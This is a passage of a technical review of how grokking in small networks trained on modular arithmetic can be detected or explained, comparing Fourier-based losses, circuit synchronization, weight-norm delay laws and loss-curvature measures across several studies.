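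The early representation is easy to overlook in the losses because it records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd, which narrows 120 candidates to 60. This information alone could lower a network's loss from ln 120, about 4.79, to ln 60, about 4.09. The finished network relies much more on the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Deleting that representation raised the loss to 7.23, while deleting the even-or-odd one raised it only to 0.0006. A curve built from both mainly follows the standard representation, so the "memorization" phase in this network includes the complete formation of the even-or-odd representation, a small part of the final algorithm.

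Chughtai and colleagues describe the phases as partially overlapping. In another seed, the network grokked twice. Test loss fell when the standard representation became dominant, leveled off while the network learned a five-dimensional representation around epoch 100,000, and then fell again. A single sequence of three phases doesn't fit that run, and a detector that fired twice during it would be correct.

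Even for addition, He and colleagues divide the phases differently. In their account, the network already holds a distorted Fourier solution after memorization, and weight decay later prunes the frequencies that don't belong to it. Nanda and colleagues describe the key frequencies as unused during memorization. The two groups studied different architectures, so both may be right about their own networks. But the date when the Fourier solution begins depends partly on whether a weak, noisy version counts.

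### Key frequencies known only afterwards

Computing either loss requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by transforming the output weights of the finished network and picking the frequencies that stood out. The curves were therefore reconstructed after training and could not have been plotted partway through the standard run, such as at epoch 3,000.

In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggest a version of excluded loss that can be computed during training. It is the largest of 56 excluded losses, each computed with a different frequency deleted, so it requires 56 evaluations per checkpoint. They report that the resulting curves are broadly similar but don't show them.

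The maximum would also register a frequency that the network used for a while and then dropped, but a measure based on the finished network would not. Chughtai and colleagues saw a similar change in a related task, where some small networks dropped the even-or-odd representation late in training, after they had already generalized. This freed capacity for a more useful representation.

But an observer using the maximum must still know that the task calls for Fourier waves. The maximum may also be less sensitive, because deleting one frequency leaves the others in place. In the worked sum 50 + 80, removing frequency 52 cuts the right answer's lead over candidate 33 from 2.41 to 0.76 without reversing it. Deleting any one key frequency still raised the loss substantially in the standard run, but in a network with eight or nine frequencies, the remaining ones would probably compensate better.

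Nanda and colleagues offer no comparable fix for restricted loss. Taking the maximum or minimum over single frequencies would not work, because one frequency alone barely separates the right answer from its neighbors on the circle. An observer would have to guess the whole set of frequencies from the current checkpoint.

Researchers can choose the wrong terms to keep even with hindsight. Chughtai and colleagues adapted both losses to general groups by keeping or deleting directions in the hidden layer instead of waves in the scores. For their network trained on permutations, restricted loss keeps 17 of the 128 directions. The method assumes that memorized answers don't concentrate in those directions. When they applied it to transformers trained on addition modulo 113, restricted loss averaged 0.021 over four seeds, while the full networks had a test loss of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. In the standard run,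 by contrast, keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss. One poor network out of four could account for the high average, but when restricted loss ends far above test loss, the kept terms leave out something the network uses.

Other researchers have reused the split more easily on tasks whose rule is simple to write down. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) plots restricted and excluded accuracy for addition modulo 197 and finds that dominant frequencies emerge during grokking. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapts the two losses to a parity task whose correct outputs form a checkerboard.

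### Measures that need no key frequencies

Gromov measured how periodic the weights are without asking which frequencies they favor. For each hidden unit, he took the Fourier transform of its input weights, scaled the components so that their squares add up to 1, and summed their fourth powers:

IPR = Σ |w_ν|⁴

This is the inverse participation ratio, borrowed from physics, where it measures how concentrated a wave is. If m components share the total equally, it equals 1/m, so random weights score close to zero and a clean wave scores high. Gromov averaged it over all hidden units.

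The average rose slowly from the start of training. Its growth sped up at grokking, stayed at the faster rate after test accuracy reached 100%, and then leveled off. Because the average rose from the first step, only the speed-up can be dated. The average ended below the value for Gromov's exact solution, which indicates that some noise remained in the trained weights. Like the Gini coefficient, the measure tracks the removal of noise more closely than the first appearance of the algorithm.

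The inverse participation ratio and the Gini coefficient used by Nanda and colleagues can give conflicting results for a finished network. The inverse participation ratio is computed for each hidden unit separately, while the Gini coefficient pools the units before comparing frequencies. In Gromov's network, each unit has its own frequency, but the units together cover all frequencies. The inverse participation ratio would therefore be high and a pooled Gini coefficient would be close to zero, even though the network adds perfectly.

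This problem arises in practice with networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay. Nanda and colleagues measured Gini coefficients of 0.55–0.80 for the embeddings of networks that generalized with weight decay, but only 0.19–0.26 with dropout, even though the dropout networks also reached at least 99.6% test accuracy. A threshold set on the weight-decay runs would have missed every transition in the dropout runs. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout forces the network to keep redundant copies of its computation, and that the dropout networks may also have needed more training.

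Which measure is useful also depends on the operation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes two measures computed from the weights. Fourier Frequency Density is low when a few frequencies dominate, and Fourier Coefficient Ratio is low when the waves are mostly cosines or mostly sines. The first fell as networks grokked addition, and the second fell as they grokked multiplication. Someone who tracked only one could therefore miss a change in a network trained on an operation that the measure doesn't suit.

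### Circuit synchronization

In a trained network, most hidden units respond to a single frequency. Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, used the agreement between units as a detector. The method averages each unit's activation over all input pairs with the same sum, and a Fourier transform of the resulting profile gives the unit's strongest frequency. If P is the share of units that have the most popular strongest frequency, and F is the number of frequencies available, the score is

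(P − 1/F) / (1 − 1/F).

The measure is 0 if the units are spread evenly over all frequencies and 1 if they all have the same frequency. An observer can compute it from any checkpoint without knowing how training will end.

In the first version of the paper, Sivasankar trained two-layer transformers on addition in nine configurations, with moduli from 53 to 131, and reported that the score consistently passed 0.80 before accuracy on unseen pairs reached 95%. The lead ranged from 500 to 3,000 steps and averaged 1,722. Checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so the shortest leads span only one checkpoint interval. Truong cites the result as a contrast to effective rank, which settles only after grokking.

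Sivasankar also computed a form of restricted loss without hindsight, by keeping the seven most popular frequencies at each checkpoint. This loss fell below 0.5 at the same checkpoint as grokking in eight configurations and 1,500 steps later in the ninth. The result is consistent with the standard run, where restricted loss starts to fall before grokking, because Nanda and colleagues dated the start of the decline, while a loss of 0.5 comes near the end of the fall from about 4.7.

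These results are now weak evidence. In a revised version, Sivasankar withdraws the claims that synchronization causes grokking and that it is the earliest available predictor, and acknowledges that a reader found numerical inconsistencies in the first version. The revision neither includes nor relies on the experiments on addition. The original significance test was also uninformative because it shuffled the strongest frequencies among the units. This leaves the share of the most common frequency unchanged, so every shuffle gave the same score as the real network.

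Even if the lead on addition had held up, we would have little reason to expect one in the standard run. A network whose units were divided equally among five key frequencies would score only about 0.19 even after learning the complete algorithm, and the threshold is 0.80. The first version also reported that the score rose only after grokking in a one-layer transformer, which is the architecture of the standard run.

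In the revised study, which is much more careful, Sivasankar trained 180 networks, 20 on each of nine tasks, and required the score to stay above 0.50 for 500 steps. Three of the tasks were multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113. The nonzero numbers modulo a prime are all powers of one suitable number, so multiplying them means adding exponents. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3. If one lists the answers in order of their exponents, the waves of the addition algorithm reappear.

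Sivasankar used the same activations and changed only the order of the answers. In 59 of the 60 networks, the score reached the threshold earlier when the answers were listed by exponent than when they were in ordinary order. In ordinary order, the score rarely rose before grokking, doing so in 3 of 20 runs for modulus 97. The first version reported that synchronization lagged by 10,000 steps on multiplication and attributed this to the operation, but it had averaged the activations over a + b, which is not the answer to a multiplication task. A late signal from a Fourier-based detector may therefore mean only that the observer chose the wrong Fourier basis.

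Synchronization preceded grokking by an average of 1,960 steps for modulus 59, 1,237 for modulus 97 and 405 for modulus 113, though for modulus 113 it came at or after grokking in 7 of the 20 runs. Sivasankar regards such leads as weak evidence. In all 179 runs that grokked, memorization was complete before grokking began, and its average lead was longer than synchronization's. Any quantity that changes while a network fits its training set will therefore change before grokking. Excluded loss has the same problem in the standard run.

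A useful warning would also have to come earlier in runs that grok earlier, but the dates of synchronization and grokking were only weakly related. Within tasks, their rank correlation was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the runs synchronized and grokked in the same order. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between synchronization and grokking varied more from seed to seed than the date of grokking did, so adding the average gap to the date of synchronization would have predicted grokking less accurately than using the task's average grokking date.

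## Weight norm as a detector and as a cause

An observer can compute the weight norm from any checkpoint without knowing the key frequencies or even the task. Weight decay acts directly on the norm, so the norm could be a cause of grokking as well as a sign of it. Researchers have tested both possibilities, and the evidence for the norm as a cause is much stronger than for the norm as a detector.

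### The norm curve in the standard run

Nanda and colleagues plotted the sum of squared weights, V, for the standard run. It fell smoothly during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, with a bend in the curve at each phase. Whether V leads or lags depends on which bend one uses:

| Feature of the curve | Approximate epoch | Compared with the start of the fall in test loss |
|---|---|---|
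| Smooth fall begins | 1,400 | leads by 8,000 epochs |
| Steep fall begins | 9,400 | coincides |
| Steep fall ends | 14,000 | lags by 4,600 epochs |

The first bend comes early, but it coincides with the end of memorization, which training loss already shows. The second bend is the most distinctive, but test loss is also dropping by then. V therefore marks the start of cleanup but gives no warning of it. The timing is also imprecise, because a change of slope becomes clear only some time after it happens. Some agreement with the phase boundaries was inevitable, since Nanda and colleagues drew them partly from this curve.

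At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, weight decay alone would divide V by e¹⁶, or nearly nine million, over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. A network with such tiny weights could not keep its training loss low, so the training loss gradient must have restored most of what weight decay removed. The slow, smooth fall in V before epoch 9,400 reflects the small difference between the two.

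### Why weight decay favors the Fourier solution

Once training loss is near zero, a network that has memorized its examples and one that adds fit the training data almost equally well. Weight decay then favors the solution that produces the same scores with smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues based their 2023 explanation of grokking on this difference, which they call circuit efficiency. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) summarizes the explanation as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit that reaches the same training loss with a smaller norm but takes longer to learn.

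The invented network used earlier to explain excluded loss also illustrates the competition. On training pairs, its Fourier part adds G to the score of the right answer and its memorized part adds M, with G + M = 16. Suppose that each part has its own two layers of weights. Multiplying all the weights in a part by s multiplies both its score and its sum of squares by s², so the sum of squares is proportional to the score. Assume that each unit of score adds 30 to the sum of squares for memorization and 10 for the Fourier algorithm. V is then 480 for pure memorization, 320 for an equal split and 160 for the pure Fourier solution. Moving one unit of score from M to G leaves training loss unchanged and lowers V by 20, so weight decay favors this shift until M reaches 0.

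The weight norm needed for memorization should rise with the number of training pairs, because the network has to store each pair, while the same few waves work for every pair. This may be why the standard network never generalized from 10% or 20% of the pairs. Memorizing so few pairs could require a smaller weight norm than using the waves.

Google's PAIR research group describes the exchange in a simpler task, where the network has to ignore distracting digits. Training loss rose slightly before the network generalized, because shrinking the weights made its output probabilities less accurate. Most weights moved smoothly from the memorizing solution to the generalizing one, but test loss dropped suddenly when weight decay removed the last weights connected to the distracting digits.

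An older account relies on the norm alone. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2023) compares training and test loss at different weight norms. Training loss is typically high at small norms and low at all larger ones (an L shape), while test loss is low only in a middle range (a U shape). A network that starts with a large norm can therefore fit its training data early, but it generalizes only after weight decay has brought the norm down into the middle range. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) gives a mathematical analysis of a similar sequence for small weight decay, in which training first fits the data and then reduces the norm while keeping the fit.

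### A formula for the delay

Khanh, Hoa and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned this picture into a formula. Let η be the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ and adds a correction that comes from the training loss. If the correction is negligible after memorization, then t steps later

V(t) = V_mem · (1 − ηλ)^(2t) ≈ V_mem · e^(−2ηλt),

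where V_mem is the value of V at memorization. Suppose that the network generalizes when V reaches V_post, its value after grokking. Solving for t gives

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηλ).

Khanh and colleagues prove their law only up to a constant factor, and they write ηλ where this derivation has 2ηλ. The 2 comes from defining V as the sum of squared weights. Under the formula, halving the weight decay doubles the delay if the norms stay the same. Doubling V_mem adds only about 350 steps at the standard run's settings.

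In the main test, Khanh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on half of all pairs modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten seeds for each weight decay. They dated memorization to the first step where accuracy on the training pairs exceeded 99%, and grokking to the first step where accuracy on the unseen pairs exceeded 99%.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean grokking step | V_mem | V_post | ln(V_mem/V_post) | Normalized delay |
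|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 1.94 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 2.37 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 2.40 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 2.28 | 434 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 | about 0 | – |

At a weight decay of 0.1, V fell by a factor of 6.9, whose natural logarithm is about 1.93. Dividing this by 2 · 0.001 · 0.1 = 0.0002 gives a predicted delay of about 9,700 steps. The measured delay was about 12,100 steps, so the prediction is 20% too low.

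The normalized delay is the measured delay multiplied by the weight decay and divided by the logarithm. Under the formula it would be 500 in every row, but the measured values fall from 625 to 434 as weight decay rises. When weight decay increases from 0.1 to 1.0, the measured delay shrinks about twelvefold, compared with 8.5-fold under the formula. Khanh and colleagues consider the normalized delay stable enough to support the law.

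At the lowest weight decay in the sweep, 0.01, the formula implies a delay of around 100,000 steps, so the 15,000-step runs were too short to test it. The result at the highest, 2.0, conflicts with the formula. V was nearly the same at memorization and at the end, so the formula gives almost no delay, but the three runs that grokked needed more than 40,000 steps on average.

In other comparisons, the calculated delay also changes in the right direction but by the wrong amount. When Khanh and colleagues lowered the learning rate twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, the mean grokking step rose about 120-fold, from 840 to 100,350. The delay was 3.5 times as long on multiplication modulo 97 as on addition. They attribute this to the larger norm at memorization, but the logarithm of the norm ratio was only 1.2 times as large. Across addition tasks with moduli from 53 to 127, measured and calculated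 delays had a correlation of 0.91, but the measured delay shrank by a factor of 3.6 from the smallest modulus to the largest, while the logarithm shrank by a factor of 1.7.

One reason for these errors is that shrinking all the weights together hardly changes which answer scores highest. The network also has to replace the memorized part with the Fourier part, and the derivation doesn't cover how fast that happens.

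### Forecasts from the norm

V_post is unknown until the network groks, so a forecast has to estimate it. Khanh and colleagues fitted an exponential decay to V over the first 100 steps after memorization and used the value at which the curve levels off as their estimate. Over 60 seeds at one setting, the forecasts were off by 34.6% on average, and 57 were too long. The standard deviation of the actual delays was only about 19% of their mean, so forecasting the average delay for every seed would have given an average error of roughly 15%, assuming the delays are normally distributed.

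Khanh, Hoa and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, replaced V_post with a fixed threshold, V*. A first-passage time is the time that a changing quantity takes to reach a given level for the first time. The new formula is

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ),

where κ corrects for the way AdamW scales its updates. They estimated κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501 from one setting of a one-layer transformer and kept both values fixed. At that setting, the norm at memorization was about 109, so V_mem was about 11,900. The logarithm of 11,900/2,501 is 1.56, and dividing by 2 · 0.252 · 0.001 gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

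On 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays, the average error was 17.7%, although the delays differed by up to a factor of 41. An error this size is about as low as a forecast can get, since seeds at the same setting differ by around 20%. The error was 18.0% when they added a network without attention, and 23.3% over 46 runs that also included other moduli. For modulus 53 the error was 67%, and they suspect that V* also depends on the size of the task.

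The constant κ does not carry over well between networks. Its typical value ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 across four architectures, and both extremes came from versions of a two-layer transformer. The two papers by the same group also report different rates of shrinkage in V for one-layer transformers at the same learning rate and weight decay, about 0.14% per step in the first paper and 0.05% in the second. Part of the difference arises because only the first fit included a floor.

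Most of the forecasting success probably comes from ηλ, which the experimenter chooses before training. In separate regressions on these runs, the learning rate explained 98% of the variation in delay and the weight decay 99%. The logarithm of V_mem/V_post explained 8%, with a fitted exponent of −0.91 instead of the +1 that the law requires. Khanh and colleagues regard fits to each run's V curve as a stronger test, and the curves did follow an exponential closely. But a close fit shows only that the norm shrinks as expected, not that the size of the norm gap determines when the network generalizes.

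*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) supports the same reading. In 14 runs with a clear delay, the norm at memorization had almost no correlation with the grokking time (rank correlation 0.06), but runs whose norm fell faster grokked sooner. By the time of generalization, the norm had fallen to a median of 0.42 of its value at memorization, with the middle half of the runs between 0.31 and 0.54. A norm that shrinks exponentially takes nearly twice as long to reach 0.31 as to reach 0.54, so a threshold on this ratio would date generalization only roughly, even though the norm fell in all 14 runs.

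### Holding the norm in place

Correlations cannot establish whether the weight norm controls grokking or falls because of something else that does. In the first-passage study, Khanh and colleagues intervened right after memorization, freezing the norm in three networks and switching off weight decay in three others. None of these six networks grokked, while all three left alone did.

They also treated all the weights as one long vector and measured how far its direction had turned since memorization. The networks that grokked had turned by about 47 degrees at the transition, whereas the other six stopped near 12 degrees. In the networks that grokked, the norm settled about four times as fast as the direction. Khanh and colleagues conclude that the norm and the direction must both reach a threshold. The slower change in direction would then determine when the transition happens, while the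 fall in the norm lets the direction change in a reasonable time.

Six networks that failed to grok within a fixed number of steps might still have grokked later. Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by holding the norm at several levels and training for longer. Their main network had two layers and no attention, and it learned addition modulo 59 from 40% of the pairs. Left alone, it grokked when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. In the other runs, they let the network memorize first and then rescaled all its weights after every step, so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple ρ of this value. Each such run started from the same weights and data as an undisturbed one. The median results over 16 seeds at a learning rate of 0.001 were:

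| Multiple ρ | Norm | Median grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every level in the table, so no single norm is required. The grokking time grew exponentially,

T_grok ∝ e^(αρ),

with α = 7.64 in a finer sweep from 0.85 to 1.25. Raising the norm by a tenth of its normal grokking value therefore roughly doubles the wait. No network held at ρ = 1.30 grokked before step 20,000, and an experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. Khanh and colleagues report that they had drawn this conclusion themselves from shorter runs. The frozen networks in the first-passage study may have failed for the same reason.

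Several controls support the interpretation that weight norm causally affects grokking time. Rescaling at ρ = 1.00 caused essentially no delay, so repeated rescaling alone does not explain the effect. A single rescaling changed little, because the norm soon returned to its usual path. Stronger regularization could explain the speed-up at low norms, since higher weight decay produced the same combination of norm and grokking time, but it cannot explain the slowdown at high norms, because no freely trained network combined such high norms with such long delays.

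The exponential law overpredicts the delay at ρ = 1.30, where the measured delay was about 0.7 times the predicted value for modulus 59 and 0.4 times for modulus 41. The delays for four moduli from 41 to 71 fitted a common exponent of about 7.5. With modulus 31, the network did not grok within the training budget when its norm was held at 0.85 of the usual value, perhaps because the weights were too small to form the solution efficiently. A one-layer transformer followed a law of the same form with an exponent of 15.45, so the sensitivity to the norm depends on the architecture.

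Adding layer normalization, which rescales activations inside the network, largely removed the effect. The scale of most weights then has little influence on the output, and holding any one group of weights at a high norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two. The result may therefore not carry over to the many transformers that use some form of normalization.

### When the norm changes

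These experiments concern how long the network takes to generalize, not whether the norm curve gives advance notice. In a review of earlier detectors, Golwala writes that the norm usually shifts at or after the transition, which limits its value as an early signal. This agrees with the standard run, where the norm falls fastest during cleanup.

A late shift in the norm is consistent with the clamping results. Golwala's remark is about when a freely moving norm changes, while the clamping experiments fix the norm and measure how long grokking takes. A norm that is still too high can delay grokking for thousands of steps without any distinct change that could serve as a warning.

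*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026), a study of addition modulo 37, appears to disagree with Golwala. It compares the weight norm with a new detector and reports that the norm gives a slightly earlier signal "through its continued decrease". But a steady decrease does not mark a specific time. The norm also decreases throughout circuit formation in the standard run, so treating any decrease as a signal would raise an alarm from the end of memorization onward.

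A threshold on the weight norm is a better candidate for dating the transition. In the clamping study's undisturbed runs modulo 59, the norm at grokking was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the training share was 30% or 65%. With a weight decay of 3, it stayed close to 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, while the grokking time changed sevenfold. The norm drops by about 1.5% as test accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, so these differences are not much larger than the change during the transition itself. An observer who knew the threshold could tell fairly accurately when a new run of the same kind was grokking.

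However, the threshold has to come from earlier runs of the same kind, because it varies with the training setup. It was about 63, 55 and 49 at weight decays of 0.3, 1 and 3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus went from 29 to 97. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found a similar norm at grokking in five networks of equal width, with a spread of 14.5%. Grokking came near the bottom of the fall in weight norm, where the curve is flattening, so a small error in the threshold causes a large error in the estimated time of grokking.

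The norm can also rise during grokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular addition and subtraction without weight decay while their norm rose throughout. *Two Speeds of Learning* cites the same pattern in the study that describes grokking as a transition from lazy to rich training. A detector triggered only by a falling norm would miss these transitions. Truong describes a small network, trained with a weight decay of 0.5, whose norm roughly doubled well after it had grokked. The doubling reflected a real internal change, a late simplification of the input table, but mistaking it for the test transition would date grokking far too late.

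*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) separates the norm from another candidate signal, a measure of how widely the network's internal representation spreads over different directions. In 30 runs that controlled for the norm, the evidence suggested that the immediate precursor of generalization was a collapse in this spread rather than a change in the norm.

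The clamped runs show most clearly how a quantity can affect when a transition happens without showing that it has happened. Their weight norm is constant once the clamp begins, so a detector based on it would miss every transition. Yet the value at which the norm is clamped determines whether the median network groks after about 1,500 steps or 28,000. Detecting when the Fourier solution takes over in these runs requires measuring something that changes with the solution itself.

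## Curvature of the loss: sharpness, Hessian eigenvalues and the commutator defect

Training loss hardly changes while a network replaces memorized answers with the Fourier solution, but the curvature of the loss around the current weights can change. Two networks with equal loss may differ in how much a small shift in their weights would increase the loss. Measuring curvature requires only the training pairs, not knowledge of the key frequencies. Researchers have studied curvature both as a warning sign of grokking and as a possible cause.

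### Measuring curvature without the full Hessian

The gradient contains the slope of the loss along every weight. The Hessian contains the second derivatives, which describe how each slope changes with each weight. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. For the loss L = 5x² − y², the Hessian has 10 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. From the origin, a step of 0.1 along x raises the loss by 0.05, and the same step along y lowers it by 0.01.

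The largest eigenvalue, here 10, is the sharpness. The smallest, here −2, is negative when the loss curves downwards in some direction, which means the weights are not at a minimum. The trace, here 8, is the sum of all eigenvalues.

The Hessian of a network with 290,000 weights has about 84 billion entries, so researchers avoid writing it out and multiply it by one vector v at a time. The product is the rate at which the gradient g changes as the weights θ move along v. For a small ε,

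Hv ≈ (g(θ + εv) − g(θ)) / ε.

Automatic differentiation computes the same product exactly, with about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian, rescaling it each time, until it points along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value. To find the smallest eigenvalue, one applies the method to −H, adding a constant multiple of the identity if positive curvature would otherwise dominate. The Lanczos method combines the vectors from every step and usually converges faster. To estimate the trace, one averages v · Hv over random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1, because the off-diagonal terms cancel on average.

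### Different sharpness, same function

Networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. For example, a single ReLU unit with positive input weight w and output weight a, trained to output 1 for the input 1, has loss ½(aw − 1)². All pairs with aw = 1 give the same function, but the Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and a² + w², so the sharpness is 2 when a = w = 1 and 100.01 when a = 0.1 and w = 10. A rise in sharpness during training can therefore reflect a change in the relative scale of the layers rather than a new algorithm.

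*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) uses relative flatness, a measure that cancels this kind of rescaling. It combines the curvature of the last layer with the products of its weights, and low values mean a flat solution. In a two-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic for a million steps, relative flatness stayed high during memorization and dropped sharply only when generalization began, so it gives no advance warning of the test transition.

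The drop may partly repeat what the weight norm already shows. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, writes the version that Han and colleagues computed as

‖W‖² · average of (1 − ‖p‖²) ‖φ‖²,

where W is the last layer's weight matrix, φ is the vector of activations that enters it, and p is the vector of output probabilities. The first factor falls when weight decay shrinks the last layer. The term 1 − ‖p‖² depends on confidence. It is about 0.02 when the right answer has a probability of 99% and about 0.0002 at 99.99%, although the answer is the same. Ordinary sharpness under cross-entropy loss has the same weakness, so a network that has memorized its examples with great confidence can look very flat.

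### The commutator defect

Xu avoids the Hessian and instead measures whether the order of two training updates matters. At each checkpoint, the procedure is:

1. Draw two batches of training pairs, A and B.
2. From the current weights, take a gradient step on A and then one on B.
3. Return to the starting weights and take the two steps in the opposite order.
4. Divide the distance between the two end points by the product of the lengths of the first step on A and the first step on B.

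With step size η, the commutator defect is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ · ‖η g_B‖).

Suppose a network has a single weight θ = 1, the loss on A is 2θ² and the loss on B is ½(θ − 3)². With η = 0.1, a step on A moves the weight to 0.6, and a step on B then moves it to 0.84. In the opposite order, the weight moves to 1.2 and then to 0.72. The end points differ by 0.12, and the first steps have lengths 0.4 and 0.2, so D = 0.12 / (0.4 × 0.2) = 1.5. If both losses were linear with the same starting slopes, the weight would end at 0.8 in either order and D would be 0.

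For small steps, the mismatch is approximately

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the two batch losses. The defect therefore responds to curvature, but it is not a direct measure of sharpness. Two batches with identical losses would give a defect of zero however curved those losses were. The size of the gradient also matters. If all gradients shrank tenfold while the Hessians stayed the same, D would grow tenfold. Gradients and curvature both tend to shrink as a network becomes confident, so a rise in D can come from either side of the ratio.

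Xu reports the median defect over nine pairs of batches, with η = 0.001. Each pair requires four gradient computations, so each measurement requires 36. The onset is the first step at which the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements.

### Six operations modulo 97

Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations, using three seeds for each. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the networks grokked addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b². They never generalized on a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab.

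In all 12 runs that grokked, the commutator defect began its sharp rise 600–1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, and 1,117 steps before on average. In one addition run, the rise began at step 2,000 and the network grokked at step 3,100. Xu treats memorization as complete by step 500, so this onset reflects more than the network having fitted its training pairs, unlike the minimum of excluded loss in the standard run.

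Xu attributes the rise to the two largest singular values of the attention matrices becoming nearly equal. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. When the two largest are nearly equal, small updates can easily rotate the corresponding directions, so the order of updates matters more. In the same addition run, the two values became nearly equal at step 1,700, and one dominated by step 2,800.

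The controls limit what the onset can forecast. Networks that grokked reached defects 10 to 1,000 times those of the controls that never generalized. Relative to their own baselines, the defects grew at least 513-fold in the runs that grokked, but they also grew 30- to 50-fold on the two operations that were never learned. That is well above the tenfold threshold, so the rule would also signal an onset in those runs unless the absolute minimum of 20 prevented it. A threshold of 100 times baseline would have separated the two groups over whole runs, but their curves overlap early in training, and the totals don't show whether the defect would have passed that threshold before test accuracy rose.

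Xu then varied the learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.01. The lead was 24% of the time to grokking at a learning rate of 0.003, 43% at 0.001 and 95% at 0.00003. Xu regards this as an improvement in the warning and describes the lead as growing as the 1.27th power of the grokking time. This power law can't hold indefinitely, because the lead can't exceed the length of the run.

Judging by the same numbers, the onset doesn't seem to mark a fixed stage of the change from memorization to the Fourier solution. Grokking took about 50 times as long at the lowest learning rate as at 0.001, but the onset came only about five times as late. If a lower learning rate mainly slows the same process down, an onset tied to one phase boundary should be delayed by about the same factor as grokking.

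The onset rule also appears to miss many transitions. The four learnable operations grokked at all six learning rates, for a total of 72 runs across three seeds, but only 43 runs had a detectable onset and entered the fit. At the highest learning rate, the defect peaked at only about 20–60, barely above the absolute minimum. This weakens Xu's description of the onset as a necessary precondition for grokking, at least under this rule.

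Xu concludes that the geometric signals do not combine into a predictor of which runs will generalize. The defect separates runs that generalize from runs that don't only in hindsight. Another measure, how closely the weight updates align with the directions of the mismatch, is noisy and overlaps between the two groups. A third, the share of the mismatch outside the main directions of training, is almost exactly 1 in every run. Even on the learnable operations, networks trained without weight decay showed comparable growth in the defect but did not generalize.

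### Blocking and forcing the change

In Xu's experiments, the attention weights moved largely along a single line, which accounted for 68–83% of the variance of their path. To test for causes, Xu took 16 main directions from earlier training and, from step 500 of new runs, removed some or all of the gradient component orthogonal to them. Removing 75% of that component delayed grokking by 600–800 steps, or 20–25%. Removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs.

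Complete removal is weak evidence about these particular directions, because training confined to 16 random directions didn't generalize either. Partial removal is more informative. With random directions, it shifted the transition by fewer than 50 steps, but one would expect little effect from this control whatever the role of curvature. Sixteen random directions out of 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient, so Xu shrank nearly the whole gradient by a common factor, and AdamW largely ignores the gradient's overall size.

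The intervention also blocks movement rather than curvature, so the delays show that a network has to move away from the main path of training to grok, but not that the defect has to rise. In a second experiment, Xu pushed the weights along the direction of the mismatch between the two update orders, with kicks 50 to 500 times the size of a gradient step. All 27 runs, including those with random kicks, grokked at about step 3,200, no earlier than usual.

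*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) studied two other tasks: SCAN, in which the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and a Dyck task, in which it tracks how deeply parentheses are nested. The onset preceded generalization in all 11 SCAN runs with a detectable onset and a measured lead, and in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked. Perturbations that increased the defect made grokking about 32% faster on SCAN and about 50% faster on Dyck, although strong ones destabilized the SCAN networks. The defect's causal role therefore depends on the task, and the result for modular arithmetic was negative.

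### Negative curvature with and without grokking

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, measured the Hessian more directly. The networks learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, with shared layers and a separate output for each task. Xu estimated the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue by power iteration on −H. The table gives averages over three seeds, and the last column shows how long before grokking the defect onset came, as a share of the time to grokking.

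| Weight decay | Step at which addition grokked | Smallest eigenvalue | Defect lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | −63 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | −36 | 5% |
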